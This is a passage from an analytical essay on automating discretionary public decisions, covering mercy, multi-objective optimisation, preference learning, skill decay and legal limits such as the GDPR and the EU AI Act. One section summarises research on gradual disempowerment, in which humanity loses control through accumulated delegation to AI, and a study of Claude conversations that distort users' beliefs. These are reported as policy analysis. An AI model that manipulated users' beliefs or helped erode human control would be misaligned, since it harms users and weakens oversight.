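It is reasonable to test for mercy in caseworkers' decisions because they give away public money and so have to treat like cases alike. Such a test may be wrong for a lender who forgives a friend's debt with her own money, since her mercy is a gift that nobody can demand.

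By this test, the judges in the war-crimes experiment did badly. The appeal was about the defendant's guilt, and working for reconciliation after a war doesn't change what he did during it. Posner and Saran allow that a judge might take remorse as a sign that he never had a guilty intention, but that inference is weak. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so some judges may have been reacting to nationality. Posner said in his lecture that he wants a human to decide close calls so that people can argue about the decision. People can't easily do that if judges don't give their real reasons, and none of the judges in this experiment mentioned sympathy.

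Avoiding the damages cap is a better candidate for a case where discretion protected a human value. The severity of a woman's injuries is clearly relevant to how much she should receive. But her injuries were the same in every version of the case, so the experiment can't show whether judges would have applied the cap more readily to someone with a broken wrist. Full compensation also cost the driver more, and he would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself. The judges didn't respond to the details meant to arouse sympathy, such as caring for a sick aunt and having little money, though a merciful judge might be expected to notice them. They may have thought, reasonably, that such facts had nothing to do with which state's law applied.

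The weaker bail judges clearly fail the test, since a stranger's violent crime is no reason to jail somebody. The better judges considered mental health and ability to pay, which are the right kind of facts, but the study measured only whether this helped them predict misconduct. The contract experiments come closest to evidence of mercy, because participants responded to real hardship. But they decided as parties to a contract, and officials who must follow rules and fear blame may be less generous.

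None of this shows how merciful the hardship office's own caseworkers are, but the office could find out at fairly low cost. If the caseworkers respond mainly to good writing, ending their discretion would do little harm to the neediest claimants. If they respond to details such as small children or a violent husband, the office would have a list of facts that its software should consider, but it would still need someone to notice relevant facts missing from the list.

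## Whether an automated system can keep several values apart

A hardship office that tested its caseworkers for mercy could give its software a list of relevant facts and several values to serve at once. Optimisation removed hearings in the earlier model because its target included only one value. A system that took account of speed, accuracy and mercy might not have to give up any of them completely, depending on how it combined them.

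### Adding up and crossing off

Engineers have two standard methods for handling several values. One is a weighted sum, in which designers score each option on each value, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results, and the software picks the option with the highest total. Wang gives the example of self-driving cars, whose software combines safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into one number and picks the path that scores best. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view about who should bear how much risk.

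The other method looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no value can be improved without making another worse. The software records each option's result on each value separately. It removes any option if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, and it doesn't choose among the rest.

Suppose the hardship office compares four designs by how long refused claimants wait for a decision and how many of them get a hearing first:

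| Design | Average wait | Refused claimants heard first |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 1 day | 0% |
| Hearings on request | 10 days | 40% |
| Hearings before every refusal | 20 days | 100% |
| Hearings with poor scheduling | 25 days | 80% |

The office can cross off the last design, because the third is faster and hears more people. The other three form the frontier.

A weighted sum would also choose among those three, but it needs an exchange rate. Let *w* be the number of extra days' waiting that it is worth accepting to hear one more percentage point of refused claimants:

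score = *w* × (percentage heard) − (days waited)

If *w* is 0.1, the fully automatic design scores highest with −1, against −6 for hearings on request and −10 for hearings before every refusal. If *w* is 0.5, hearings before every refusal score highest with 30, against 10 for hearings on request and −1 for the automatic design. Hearings on request never score highest, because they beat the automatic design only if *w* is above 0.225 and beat hearings before every refusal only if *w* is below about 0.167. Yet an official who thinks that nobody should wait more than two weeks, and that at least some claimants must have a hearing, would choose hearings on request. A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise, which is a good reason to look at the whole frontier first.

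Her two limits amount to a third method. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes giving a donated liver to the patient who would benefit most, but not passing over someone likely to die soon for a small or uncertain gain. Using a limit avoids the need for an exchange rate, but somebody has to set the limit. If the official allowed three weeks instead of two, the office could hear everybody.

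### Who gets a liver

When a liver from a deceased donor becomes available in the United States, sending it further may reach a sicker patient. But the journey costs money, and the liver deteriorates on the way. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven kinds of rule for deciding who gets the first offer. According to Wang, they simulated hundreds of versions. One kind of rule ranks most patients by

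score = urgency − λ × distance

where λ (lambda) is the penalty for each mile. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 400 miles away, while another has an urgency of 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01, the sicker patient wins by 31 to 29. If λ is 0.02, the nearer one wins by 28 to 27. Once somebody has fixed λ, the software can rank every patient without facing another choice between urgency and distance.

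Bertsimas and colleagues ran each rule 20 times on records of patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011. They recorded deaths on the waiting list, after removal from it and after a transplant, as well as how far the livers travelled, how many went by air, how ill the recipients were and how much access varied between regions. They broke down deaths and transplants separately by age, gender and race. The study therefore used both methods, because a rule could rank patients by a weighted sum while the researchers used the frontier to compare the rules' effects on the population.

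According to Wang, a policymaker could use the frontier to see which rules she could reject whatever her priorities. Among the remaining rules, improving one outcome meant worsening another. Better prediction could save lives without this trade-off. When Bertsimas and colleagues replaced the usual urgency score with a machine-learning estimate of who would die or become too ill for a transplant within three months, simulated deaths fell by an average of 418 a year under the existing regional boundaries.

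A policy already in use may also sacrifice more efficiency than necessary. Carnegie Mellon University reports on a later study of the acuity-circles policy, which gives priority to very ill patients within set distances of the donor's hospital. One of the researchers said the policy lowered efficiency, and thought that giving every region the same ratio of donors to waiting patients would make access more equal with the smallest loss of efficiency.

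Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. The later redesign of lung allocation helps explain why. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues report in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that people largely agreed on which facts about patients should count but disagreed about the weights. Some transplant professionals wanted to keep lungs local to limit damage in transit, while others wanted to reach sicker patients further away. Federal rules required both efficiency and fairness but did not set the balance between them. The researchers therefore built a tool that showed a national committee the effects different weights would have. After public consultation, the committee's proposal became policy in March 2023.

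The researchers still had some influence on the choice of values. For the weights on travel and on children's priority, the committee adopted values that the researchers' analysis had marked as "critical". The frontier also depends on the simulation used to produce it. The researchers expected the policy to prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, a fall of about 20%, while an independent simulation predicted that it would prevent 87, a fall of 40%.

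### Choices an optimiser can't recognise as hard

Wang argues that neither standard method can identify incommensurable options. A weighted sum can't, because it reduces each option to a single number.

The Pareto method seems more promising because it doesn't rank the options on the frontier, but those options aren't all hard to choose between. A system that humiliated every claimant to save the office ten dollars a year would stay on the frontier if it were the cheapest. The frontier can also include options that someone considers equally good. In Wang's example, a shopper may not mind whether she gets three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges, and neither bundle has more of both.

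Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that machine learning always needs an objective function that outputs a single number, and that no such function can represent options that are on a par. He thought competing definitions of fairness might be on a par, in which case people would have to commit to one before software could apply it. Chang concluded that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human.

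Wang agrees that they have found a real problem but objects that they don't say which kind of AI they mean or suggest how to build a better one. They define hard choices in terms of reasons for action, and he doesn't think software responds to reasons. He adds that they don't explain why AI must recognise hard choices when people have long let simpler programs decide without recognising them. He also argues that stopping for instructions can defeat the purpose of automation, and that a self-driving car that stopped for them in traffic would be dangerous.

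He thinks it matters because there may be no correct set of exact weights, even if every expert agrees about which values count. A system that needs exact weights would then misrepresent those values. He also thinks people will be suspicious of a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard, as they would be of Sartre's student if he had chosen easily between his mother and the war. This seems less worrying at the hardship office, because people don't expect a benefits calculator to struggle over its decisions.

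### A jury of weighted sums

Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of models that score the same options. Each model adds up the same values using a slightly different set of weights that a reasonable person could accept. If one option scores highest in every model, the system chooses it. If the options tie in every model, the system treats them as equal. If the models rank the options differently, the system reports a hard choice. He borrows the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members rank them differently.

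The hardship office has in effect already consulted a jury of two, which disagreed because one member valued the average loss on an unusual claim at $5,000 and the other at $20,000. A spreadsheet can do this, so the identification problem comes from how optimisers are usually built rather than from a limit on what computers can do. But Wang offers the ensemble only as a concept and hasn't tested it on a working system.

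Engineers already run models with different weights when they think one set is correct but don't know which. Averaging can then make sense, and at the hardship office it would give $12,500. If there is no correct set, as Wang believes, averaging would only hide the disagreement. The office would also have to choose the jury carefully, because a member who valued hearings at nothing, or at a million dollars each, would make easy choices look hard.

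### Picking and resolving

Once an ensemble has flagged a late claim as a hard case, somebody still has to decide it. Wang's second problem, the resolution problem, is that AI can pick an option, perhaps at random, but can't make up its mind as a person can. Resolving a hard choice, in his sense, means forming a preference through deliberation where there was none. Sartre's student might do this by deciding what sort of son or citizen to be. Some software can adjust its own targets, but only by procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

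Wang relies on expert opinion to claim that no AI can do more than this, which is less obvious for language models. A language model can set out both sides of a late claim, settle on a principle and apply it to the next hundred claims. Wang would reply that it is only playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text. That is hard to accept if the model can issue payments, because its output then determines whether the claimant gets her money. He could still say the model has no objectives of its own to reconsider, and a well-written argument from the model wouldn't prove him wrong.

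The hardship office may not need software that can resolve hard choices. Wang himself worries that if AI could revise its own objectives, they might drift from ours and become harder to inspect. Picking at random is quick and cheap, but it would mean treating identical claims differently. The office could instead have an official set a precedent for each kind of late claim and have the software follow it.

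### Forced to choose

The office might hope to avoid setting weights by learning them from people. It could show its officials pairs of claims, ask which one deserves payment more, and fit a formula to the answers. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each claim a score:

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x − y))

Here *x* and *y* are the scores of claims X and Y. If officials choose X half the time, the scores must be equal.

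*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows how such methods can misrepresent someone with several priorities. Suppose one claimant has small children and the other has waited longer, and an official can't decide between them. If she answers at random, the formula treats the two claims as equally deserving, just as if she didn't care which the office paid. If she always chooses the claimant with children because she has to choose, the formula attributes to her a strong preference she doesn't have.

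Other priorities concern the whole set of decisions. An official who cares about equal treatment can't decide whether to pay someone who filed three days late until she knows what happens to everyone else who did. Flanigan and Si prove that a researcher can't detect the most extreme priorities of this kind by comparing single cases, even if the researcher suspects they exist.

They also simulated people who dealt with indecision by answering at random, following a bias or always putting one priority first. The formula learned much less accurately by some measures and slightly less accurately by others. Letting the simulated people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. Real officials might be less helpful, since some would probably click "undecided" to finish sooner.

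*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which participants made 37,710 comparisons of images of public spaces, using criteria such as safety and comfort. Neutral answers were common. They might have reflected a balanced trade-off or an image that showed too little, but the training method relied on majority votes for one image or the other. The participants had also begun with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and the comparisons could not recover anything lost at that stage.

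Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incommensurability from indifference in a survey. They may not need to, because an interviewer could apply the small-improvement test by asking an undecided official whether one more day of waiting would settle the matter.

### Looking for a better version

People can sometimes avoid a sacrifice by working out what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, more for one seems to mean less for the other. Then they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so giving each the part they want is better for both than the split they had in mind.

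Hearings may offer similar opportunities. Suppose a hearing lasts 30 minutes, and half of that is spent filling in forms. Claimants want longer hearings and the office wants shorter ones. If software collected the details beforehand, the hearing could take 20 minutes, with the caseworker listening throughout. Claimants would get five more minutes to explain themselves, and the office would save ten.

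London and Mohseni call this value refinement, and prove that under two conditions people can expect to gain by refining an option before they choose:

1. The value they now give the option equals the average value they expect to give it after further thought.
2. They think it possible that different ways of carrying it out will turn out to differ in value.

For example, an official gives a hearing a value of 10. Hearings can be held by telephone or in person, and she expects to discover that one kind is worth 14 and the other 6, but she has no idea which. The average is still 10. If she thinks first, she expects to learn which kind is worth 14 and choose it, for a gain of 4.

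This is only an expected gain, and in her case it depends on the alternatives. If she valued the fully automatic design at 20, she would choose it whatever she learned about hearings. Claimants may also have to wait while she thinks. And refinement doesn't always produce an option that is better on every count. If the arborist and the baker had both wanted the seeds, thinking harder would have confirmed the conflict.

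### Principles in plain language

The hardship office could give a language model written principles instead of numerical weights. One might be "Don't count money that the claimant can't safely reach." This would help the woman whose violent husband controls her savings, even if the claim form had no box for her situation, as long as she could explain it somewhere. A principle can cover cases that nobody listed in advance. Claimants can also read and argue about it, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.225.

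In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that principles don't remove the need to weigh values. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless describes a conflict without settling it, as does telling the hardship system to be merciful and to treat everyone alike. He also thinks the Pareto method only postpones the weighing until somebody has to choose from the frontier.

The office could write down what to do when principles conflict. For example, if a claimant may be in danger, the system could be told to pay first and check the claim later. This would settle an important conflict without ranking mercy above saving money in general, though new conflicts will keep appearing. Putting all ten principles in a fixed order would avoid having to write rules for the 45 pairs they form, but it would be less sensible. If mercy always came before saving money, the system would have to spend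 any amount for the slightest gain in mercy.

Training can also hide how a system weighs its principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares possible answers using written principles, and its judgments help train another model. The original version drew one principle at random for each comparison, then used the results to train a model that scored answers with a single number. Wang points out that such methods make the trade-offs during training. A reader can't tell from the principles how much weight each one ended up with.

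The only way to find out whether an automated system keeps several values apart is to test the finished model. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* examined 30,618 decisions by a version of GPT-5 about patients with the same medical need and expected benefit. The model's predicted chance of choosing a patient with a high-status job over one in hourly or service work was 30.5%. Its predicted chance of choosing an Indigenous patient over a white one was 80.7%. Some people might defend favouring patients whom doctors have often neglected, but a hospital should make that decision openly rather than learn afterwards that its software favours them.

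Newer models may behave differently from earlier ones, which disagreed with one another when researchers asked them to act as judges. They may also be better at noticing conflicts. Wang accepts that advanced language models can already say that a choice is hard and explain the case for each side. The hardship office could use that ability by giving a model several defensible versions of the office's principles and sending a claim to a caseworker if the versions led to different answers. It would need to run each version more than once to allow for chance variation.

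Spizzirri objects mainly to principles that nobody revises, because circumstances and even the meanings of words change. He accepts that fixed principles are often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and human oversight, which describes the hardship system fairly well. The office should still review its principles when caseworkers keep meeting cases the principles don't fit.

### What engineers can't decide for the office

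Engineers could help the hardship office a great deal. They could keep separate figures for speed, accuracy and hearings, discard any design that is worse than another on every count, and identify the claims whose outcome depends on which reasonable weights are chosen. They could also test whether the finished system responds to facts that should not matter. More capable AI will probably do all of this better, and may produce designs that nobody has thought of.

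But the office still has to decide which weights are reasonable. Suppose it accepts a narrow range, and the models give conflicting results for 4,000 of the 100,000 claims. Hearings for those 4,000 at $400 each would cost $1.6 million. With a wider range, the results might conflict for 20,000 claims, and the hearings would cost $8 million. A manager who wanted to save money could narrow the range until the results conflicted for hardly any claims. The software would then report, correctly by its own rules, that caseworkers had almost nothing left to decide.

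## Whether many small sacrifices add up to a large one

A claimant who no longer gets a hearing at the hardship office may still find somebody to talk to at the housing office, the tax office or her bank. If they automate too, she may have nobody. But each institution will probably assess its own system without considering the others, so every system could pass its assessment.

### Twenty systems

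Suppose twenty institutions in one city are each thinking of replacing their hearings with an automated system. Every system brings a gain of 1 (the unit doesn't matter), and the loss from *n* systems together is

loss = 0.05n²

One system on its own produces a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.05, so its reviewers approve it. If twenty teams each review one system, they approve all twenty.

| Systems | Total gain | Total loss | Net result | Loss added by the latest system |
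|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 11 | 6.05 | 4.95 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.95 |

The city does best if it stops at ten. With all twenty systems it is no better off than with none.

This result depends on the assumption that each closed route to a human being makes the remaining routes matter more. Splitting the formula in two makes the assumption easier to see:

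0.05n² = 0.05n + 0.1 × n(n − 1)/2

Here n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among *n* systems. Each system does 0.05 of harm by itself, and each pair does another 0.1. For example, a woman who can't get a hearing about her hardship payment may manage if somebody at the housing office will delay her eviction. If she can't talk to anyone there either, she may lose her home. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, which account for 19 of the total loss of 20. Reviewers who study one system in isolation won't find the loss from pairs, however careful they are.

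If losses merely add, the twenty systems do 1 of harm altogether, the city is 19 better off, and the reviewers were right every time. The interaction also has to be fairly strong. If each pair did less than 0.05 of harm instead of 0.1, even the twentieth system would be worth having. Each new system could also do less harm than the last. Perhaps a claimant in serious trouble needs help from several offices at once, so one sympathetic official is little use after the other offices have stopped listening. The first few offices to stop listening would then do most of the damage.

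Knowing the total might not stop the eleventh institution. It would get the whole gain of 1, but only 0.05 of the extra loss of 1.05 comes from its system alone. The rest comes from the combination with ten systems that other people run, so a manager who answers only for her own institution would go ahead.

Pluralists who reject a common unit of value can make the same point by counting the offices where a claimant can reach a person with the power to help her. That number could fall from twenty to zero without anyone deciding that it should.

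### A change in what people expect of justice

The formula assumes that people keep valuing hearings as they did at the start. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect automation to change those values. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standard rules. Automated judging suits codified justice because it is cheap, uniform and at least apparently impartial. As people get used to it, they may come to think that justice requires uniformity. Human judges would then look slow and erratic, giving courts a reason to automate more. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Re and Solow-Niederman call this process "value updating", in contrast to the usual picture in which each new technology leads to new legal rules.

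The law might also change to suit the software. Some definitions of murder depend on whether the killer had a "malignant heart", which is hard to establish from data. Re and Solow-Niederman imagine legislators removing such moral language so that a machine could apply the definition. Legislators could do this without anyone having argued that the moral question was unimportant.

Jotwell's example is video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal counts, but referees use it only as advice on penalties and sendings-off. People have traditionally wanted referees to be fair as well as correct in those decisions, and video may push the decisions towards the letter of the rules too. The review leaves open whether that would be bad for the game.

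A change in values may be hard to undo once programmers have written it into software. In *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) argues that translating legal rules into algorithms makes them more permanent, even where human judges work alongside the machine. Courts that develop law case by case are already conservative, and code would add another obstacle to change.

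If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, surveys will underestimate the loss, because people who have stopped expecting hearings after ten automated systems won't say they miss them. The eleventh system may then seem a smaller sacrifice than the tenth, even though it is a larger one by the standards people began with. However, Re and Solow-Niederman argue mainly from incentives, which is weaker support than a record of how people's expectations have changed.

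### Judgment that nobody practises

Institutions may also lose the ability to judge well. Šucha (2026), in *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, argues that a ministry or a court largely consists of judgment that its staff have built up over decades, much of which they couldn't write down. When software does a task for them, they don't practise the skill it requires. He cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. Savings like these tempt managers to employ fewer people, starting with the junior staff who would have learned on the job. The institution produces as much as before, so managers can't see the loss in its figures until the software makes a mistake and too few people remain who can recognise it.

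The hardship office's caseworkers presumably learn from easy claims. Someone who has read five hundred ordinary bank statements may notice the unusual one in which a wife never withdraws money. If software handles the easy claims, the office will have to train people another way.

This decay could cause the growing losses in the twenty-system example, because institutions hire trained people from one another. The hardship office can hire experienced caseworkers from the housing office only if the housing office still has them.

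There is some evidence that automation erodes employees' skills. Staff at a German bank lost theirs after software took over lending decisions. But at Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, automation left employees with mostly difficult cases, which might sharpen their judgment. The danger seems greater for beginners than for experienced staff.

The speed of the decay matters a great deal. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, a rate adapted from research on organisations, and also tries rates from 3% to 15%. If capacity shrank by a constant percentage each year, an institution would keep 74% of it after ten years at the lowest rate, 43% at the middle rate and 20% at the highest. An office could probably still function with 74% of its capacity, but with 20% it might be unable to run a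 decent hearing.

### Competing with a cheaper process

Competition may force some institutions to give up hearings they want to keep. Suppose two insurers sell the same policy. One spends $20 a year per customer to have people hear disputed claims, while the other automates the disputes and charges $20 less. Few customers expect a dispute, so many choose the cheaper policy, and the first insurer has to automate or shrink. This could happen even if most customers would pay the $20 to have both insurers keep their hearings.

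Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought machine learning would make people much better at achieving easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, without making them equally good at achieving what they really wanted, such as preventing crime. This is close to Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. He expected a gradual decline in which people got richer for a time and informed observers disagreed about whether things were going well.

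*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) puts more weight on competition. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on human work and decisions. If machines outcompete people in almost all of this work and decision-making, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, and people will have less power to make them care. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if no AI system seizes power.

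*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that reasonable decisions to delegate to AI can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. This is a much larger claim than saying people will miss their hearings. But the paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. If all twenty of a city's institutions automated their decisions but voters could bring back hearings the next year, the disempowerment would not be permanent.

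Competition is also weaker in some places. The hardship office has no rival that could take its claimants, though a finance ministry might ask why it spends $400 more per claim than an automated agency. And competition can favour the humane process if customers notice it. In the experiments on prescribed medicines, people said they were more likely to leave an insurer that let an algorithm decide. But most customers learn how an insurer handles disputes only when they have one.

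### Savings, better values and reversals

Money saved by automation can pay for human attention elsewhere. Suppose the city's twenty institutions set up a shared office, where a caseworker could intervene with any of them. If the office cost 4 and cut the loss from pairs from 19 to 5, the net result would be 20 − 1 − 5 − 4 = 10, twice as good as stopping at ten systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that AI could also make refusals easier to understand and appeals easier to bring. Using the gains from automation in these ways is probably the best answer to the worry about accumulation. But somebody has to collect the savings from twenty separate budgets, and the shared office would need caseworkers who still knew how to judge a case.

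A shift towards uniform rules may also be an improvement. Poor people in Victorian England often had to persuade local officials that they deserved help. A legal right to a fixed payment is less personal, but few people would want to go back. Discretion can also be less personal than it looks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After excluding decisions that no good simple model could explain, the researchers found that a short list of yes-or-no questions about such things as age and previous warrants reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Always predicting that the magistrate would refuse release without cash bail would have been right 82.5% of the time overall, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike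 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Defendants in Harris County therefore seem to face 21 different sets of rules, and a single published set might well be fairer.

The best objection to this reply is that people need to keep discovering which facts the rules should cover. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, builds on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that morality depends on learning to see people and situations properly, and argues that automated judging makes it harder for law to help us do so. England made controlling or coercive behaviour in a relationship a crime only in 2015. Before that, an official could easily have looked at the woman with the violent husband and seen only that she had savings. If software had fixed the relevant facts in 1990, her circumstances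 might never have been included.

People can also reverse their mistakes. Australia abandoned Robodebt, and Flint's residents even got rid of a system that worked. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes things worse and leaving out opposition and conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. A partial retreat would be well worth making in the twenty-system example, where withdrawing one system improves the net result by 0.95, as much as installing the first one did.

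However, people could check Robodebt's false debts against their payslips. Twenty systems that each work as promised would give people much less to protest about. By the time anyone wanted the hearings back, the institutions might also have lost the staff to run them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but people could still resist too late or target the wrong system.

### Testing for accumulation

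The most direct test would be to check whether closing one route does more harm where others have already closed. The hardship office could compare claimants in towns where the housing office still meets people in person to similar claimants in towns where it doesn't. If losing a hearing does as much harm in both kinds of town, the losses merely add, and reviewers can go on assessing systems one at a time. There seems to be no study of this kind. Most studies that compare software with officials look at the decisions each makes, and *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* warns that comparing decisions alone can miss the downstream effects of replacing officials with software.

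A decline in staff judgment would be easier to detect. Šucha proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can do without the software and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. The gap could also widen because the software had improved, so it would be safer to track the unassisted score as well. He also criticizes the European Union's AI Act for assessing each system separately, whereas environmental regulators learned to measure the total amount of a pollutant from all sources. For hearings, the equivalent would be regularly counting the institutions where a claimant can still reach someone who can change a decision.

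The largest body of evidence so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the rise may reflect a change in which users gave feedback. Users also rated these conversations above average, so an institution that relied on satisfaction surveys could miss a similar problem.

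None of this measures whether institutions are becoming less responsive to people, and researchers haven't yet agreed on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it early.

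The hardship office could start by asking each claimant at its trial hearings which other offices she had turned to and whether anyone there had been able to help. This would add a minute or two to each hearing, and the answers would give the office its first idea of how much its claimants depend on routes that other institutions may be about to close.

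## How courts and legislatures have limited the trade

Legislatures and courts have had to decide how far institutions may automate with incomplete evidence about what is lost. Their rules differ in how much of the efficiency gain they give up. Some forbid software to make certain decisions. Others let it decide but require a human review, an explanation or an appeal, or allow people to opt out. A society's willingness to enforce a rule doesn't prove that the rule strikes the right balance.

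### Decisions that software may not make

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Under this rule, the hardship office could automate a fixed payment to everyone with less than a certain sum in the bank, but not the choice of which late claims to excuse. The rule protects mercy by having a human decide wherever the law leaves room for it. But the more discretion officials have, the less an agency can automate, so a legislature that wants the savings can take the discretion away. Re and Solow-Niederman feared something similar, imagining legislators rewriting the definition of murder to suit a machine.

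India may soon have a more detailed list of decisions reserved for judges. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft in June, would give judges alone final authority over law, fact and justice. No court could reach a judgment, an order or a finding of fact through an algorithm alone. AI could advise on a verdict or a sentence, but the judge would have to evaluate the question independently. Courts couldn't use AI to score a defendant's risk of fleeing or reoffending, a defendant's eligibility for bail or a witness's credibility, and no authority could relax these bans. Judges couldn't excuse a bad decision made with AI's help on the grounds that the software was opaque or had invented a precedent.

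For clerical work such as transcription, translation and scheduling, the draft instead sets a presumption in favour of adopting AI, and a court that refused a tool would have to give written reasons. India has a strong motive to speed up its courts. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford puts the country's backlog at over 50 million cases in March 2026, which would take judges more than 300 years to clear at the current pace. The ban on risk scores could also mean giving up large benefits, if the gains in the New York bail simulation carried over to India.

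The draft requires officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but lets them skip this if they record their reasons in writing. This is a weakness, because an overworked judge could easily come to give the same reason every day. The rules aren't in force yet, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November. Other countries set similar limits. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* notes that Canada's Judicial Council prohibits judges from delegating decisions to AI.

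### Rules that require a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. A European hardship office could therefore automate its decisions if its parliament passed such a law.

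Article 22 of the GDPR protects a person's chance to have somebody consider her case, even though this takes staff time. An organisation might hope to save most of that time by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would have no way to get an explanation of the score, because the bank couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

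Britain has moved the other way with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows automated decisions. Its rules on them took effect in February 2026. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would matter to a hardship office because many claimants are ill. This approach costs less than a general prohibition because a human reviews only the cases of people who ask. It also gives less protection to people who don't know they can ask or are too exhausted to.

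The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on a negotiating position for the wider package. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come. Article 22 therefore still had its original wording in early December 2026.

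The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on them, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not require a human to decide each claim. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

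### Reasons, appeals and opting out

A duty to give reasons allows software to keep making decisions but makes those decisions easier to challenge. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a slightly higher income. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

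The AI Act will also entitle people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The burden of such rules depends on the software. A benefits calculator can list its reasons with very little effort, but an office using a more accurate model that is hard to interpret might have to give up some accuracy to comply.

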